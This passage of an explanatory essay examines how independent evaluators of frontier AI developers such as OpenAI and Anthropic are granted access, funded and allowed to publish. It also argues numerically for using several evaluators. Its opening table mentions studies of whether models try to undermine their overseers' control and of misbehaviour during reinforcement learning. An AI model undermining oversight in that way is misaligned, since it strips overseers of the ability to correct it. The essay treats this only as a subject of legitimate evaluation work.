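| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their overseers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves staff contacts |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
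| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's independence from OpenAI depends on the details of their agreement. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. If an employee tells Apollo about a dangerous failure, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not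 what it was.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees often point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more staff, that there were no standards yet for such arrangements, and that it expected to deepen them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the projects but argued that they fell well short of Altman's promise because none of them would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments.

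Anthropic has kept most of the September promises to one evaluator, while OpenAI has delivered several limited studies. Even at Anthropic, six people can read only a small part of what a frontier developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

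Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, is even less independent. Faculty is part of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic will pay it directly for the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a company should examine it from inside. A consultancy that earns far more from selling Claude than from testing it has a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

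### Access by law, mixed money and a right to publish

A law could remove the developer's power to choose or dismiss its examiners. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. The audit laws in Illinois and California let the company choose its auditor. Even where a law gives officials a power of access, they can leave it unused if they don't want a confrontation. The law could reduce this risk by letting evaluators apply to a court when an agency refuses to act.

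Mixed funding helps an organisation stay independent when no single contributor could do serious damage by withdrawing. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money and said this would have no influence on which projects AISI selected, as Business Today reported. Losing that share would mean funding about 12 fewer projects out of 60. AISI could survive this, so it can support research that OpenAI dislikes. If OpenAI had given four-fifths, its promise not to interfere would be less convincing, because AISI's staff would know that a quarrel might lose the project most of its money.

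Secure funding and full access are of little use to the public if the evaluator can't publish its findings. A good contract would let evaluators publish their conclusions by a fixed date, after giving the company a short period to request redactions. Someone with security clearance but no stake in the company could settle disputes about those redactions. The company would also need to pay the evaluator in advance, since it could otherwise block publication by threatening to withhold the last instalment.

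### Several bodies with different weaknesses

Suppose three bodies examine a developer that has built something dangerous, and each has a 20% chance of staying silent because of pressure from its own funder, employer or minister. If these pressures are unrelated, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.8%.

If there is also a 10% chance that the developer hides the evidence from everybody, the chance that the public hears nothing is 28% with one body and about 10.7% with three. A fourth body would lower it only to about 10.1%. With three bodies, a law that halved the developer's chance of hiding the evidence would lower it to about 5.8%. Several bodies are therefore much safer than one, but only against pressures that they don't share, and all of them need access.

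AISI is one of METR's funders, so a British budget cut could weaken both. Each additional organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another place somebody could steal them from. If the developer controls access, having several evaluators also lets it give the most access to the one it finds most agreeable and quote that one's report. Requiring every evaluator to publish would make this harder.

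More evaluators also mean more false alarms. If each of three evaluators independently has a 5% chance of wrongly calling a safe model dangerous, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will. That is tolerable if a warning only prompts others to look again, but expensive if any one evaluator can halt a release. University groups that study downloadable models are especially useful for checking a warning because they don't need the developer's permission to repeat a test, though they may not be able to download the model that caused the alarm.
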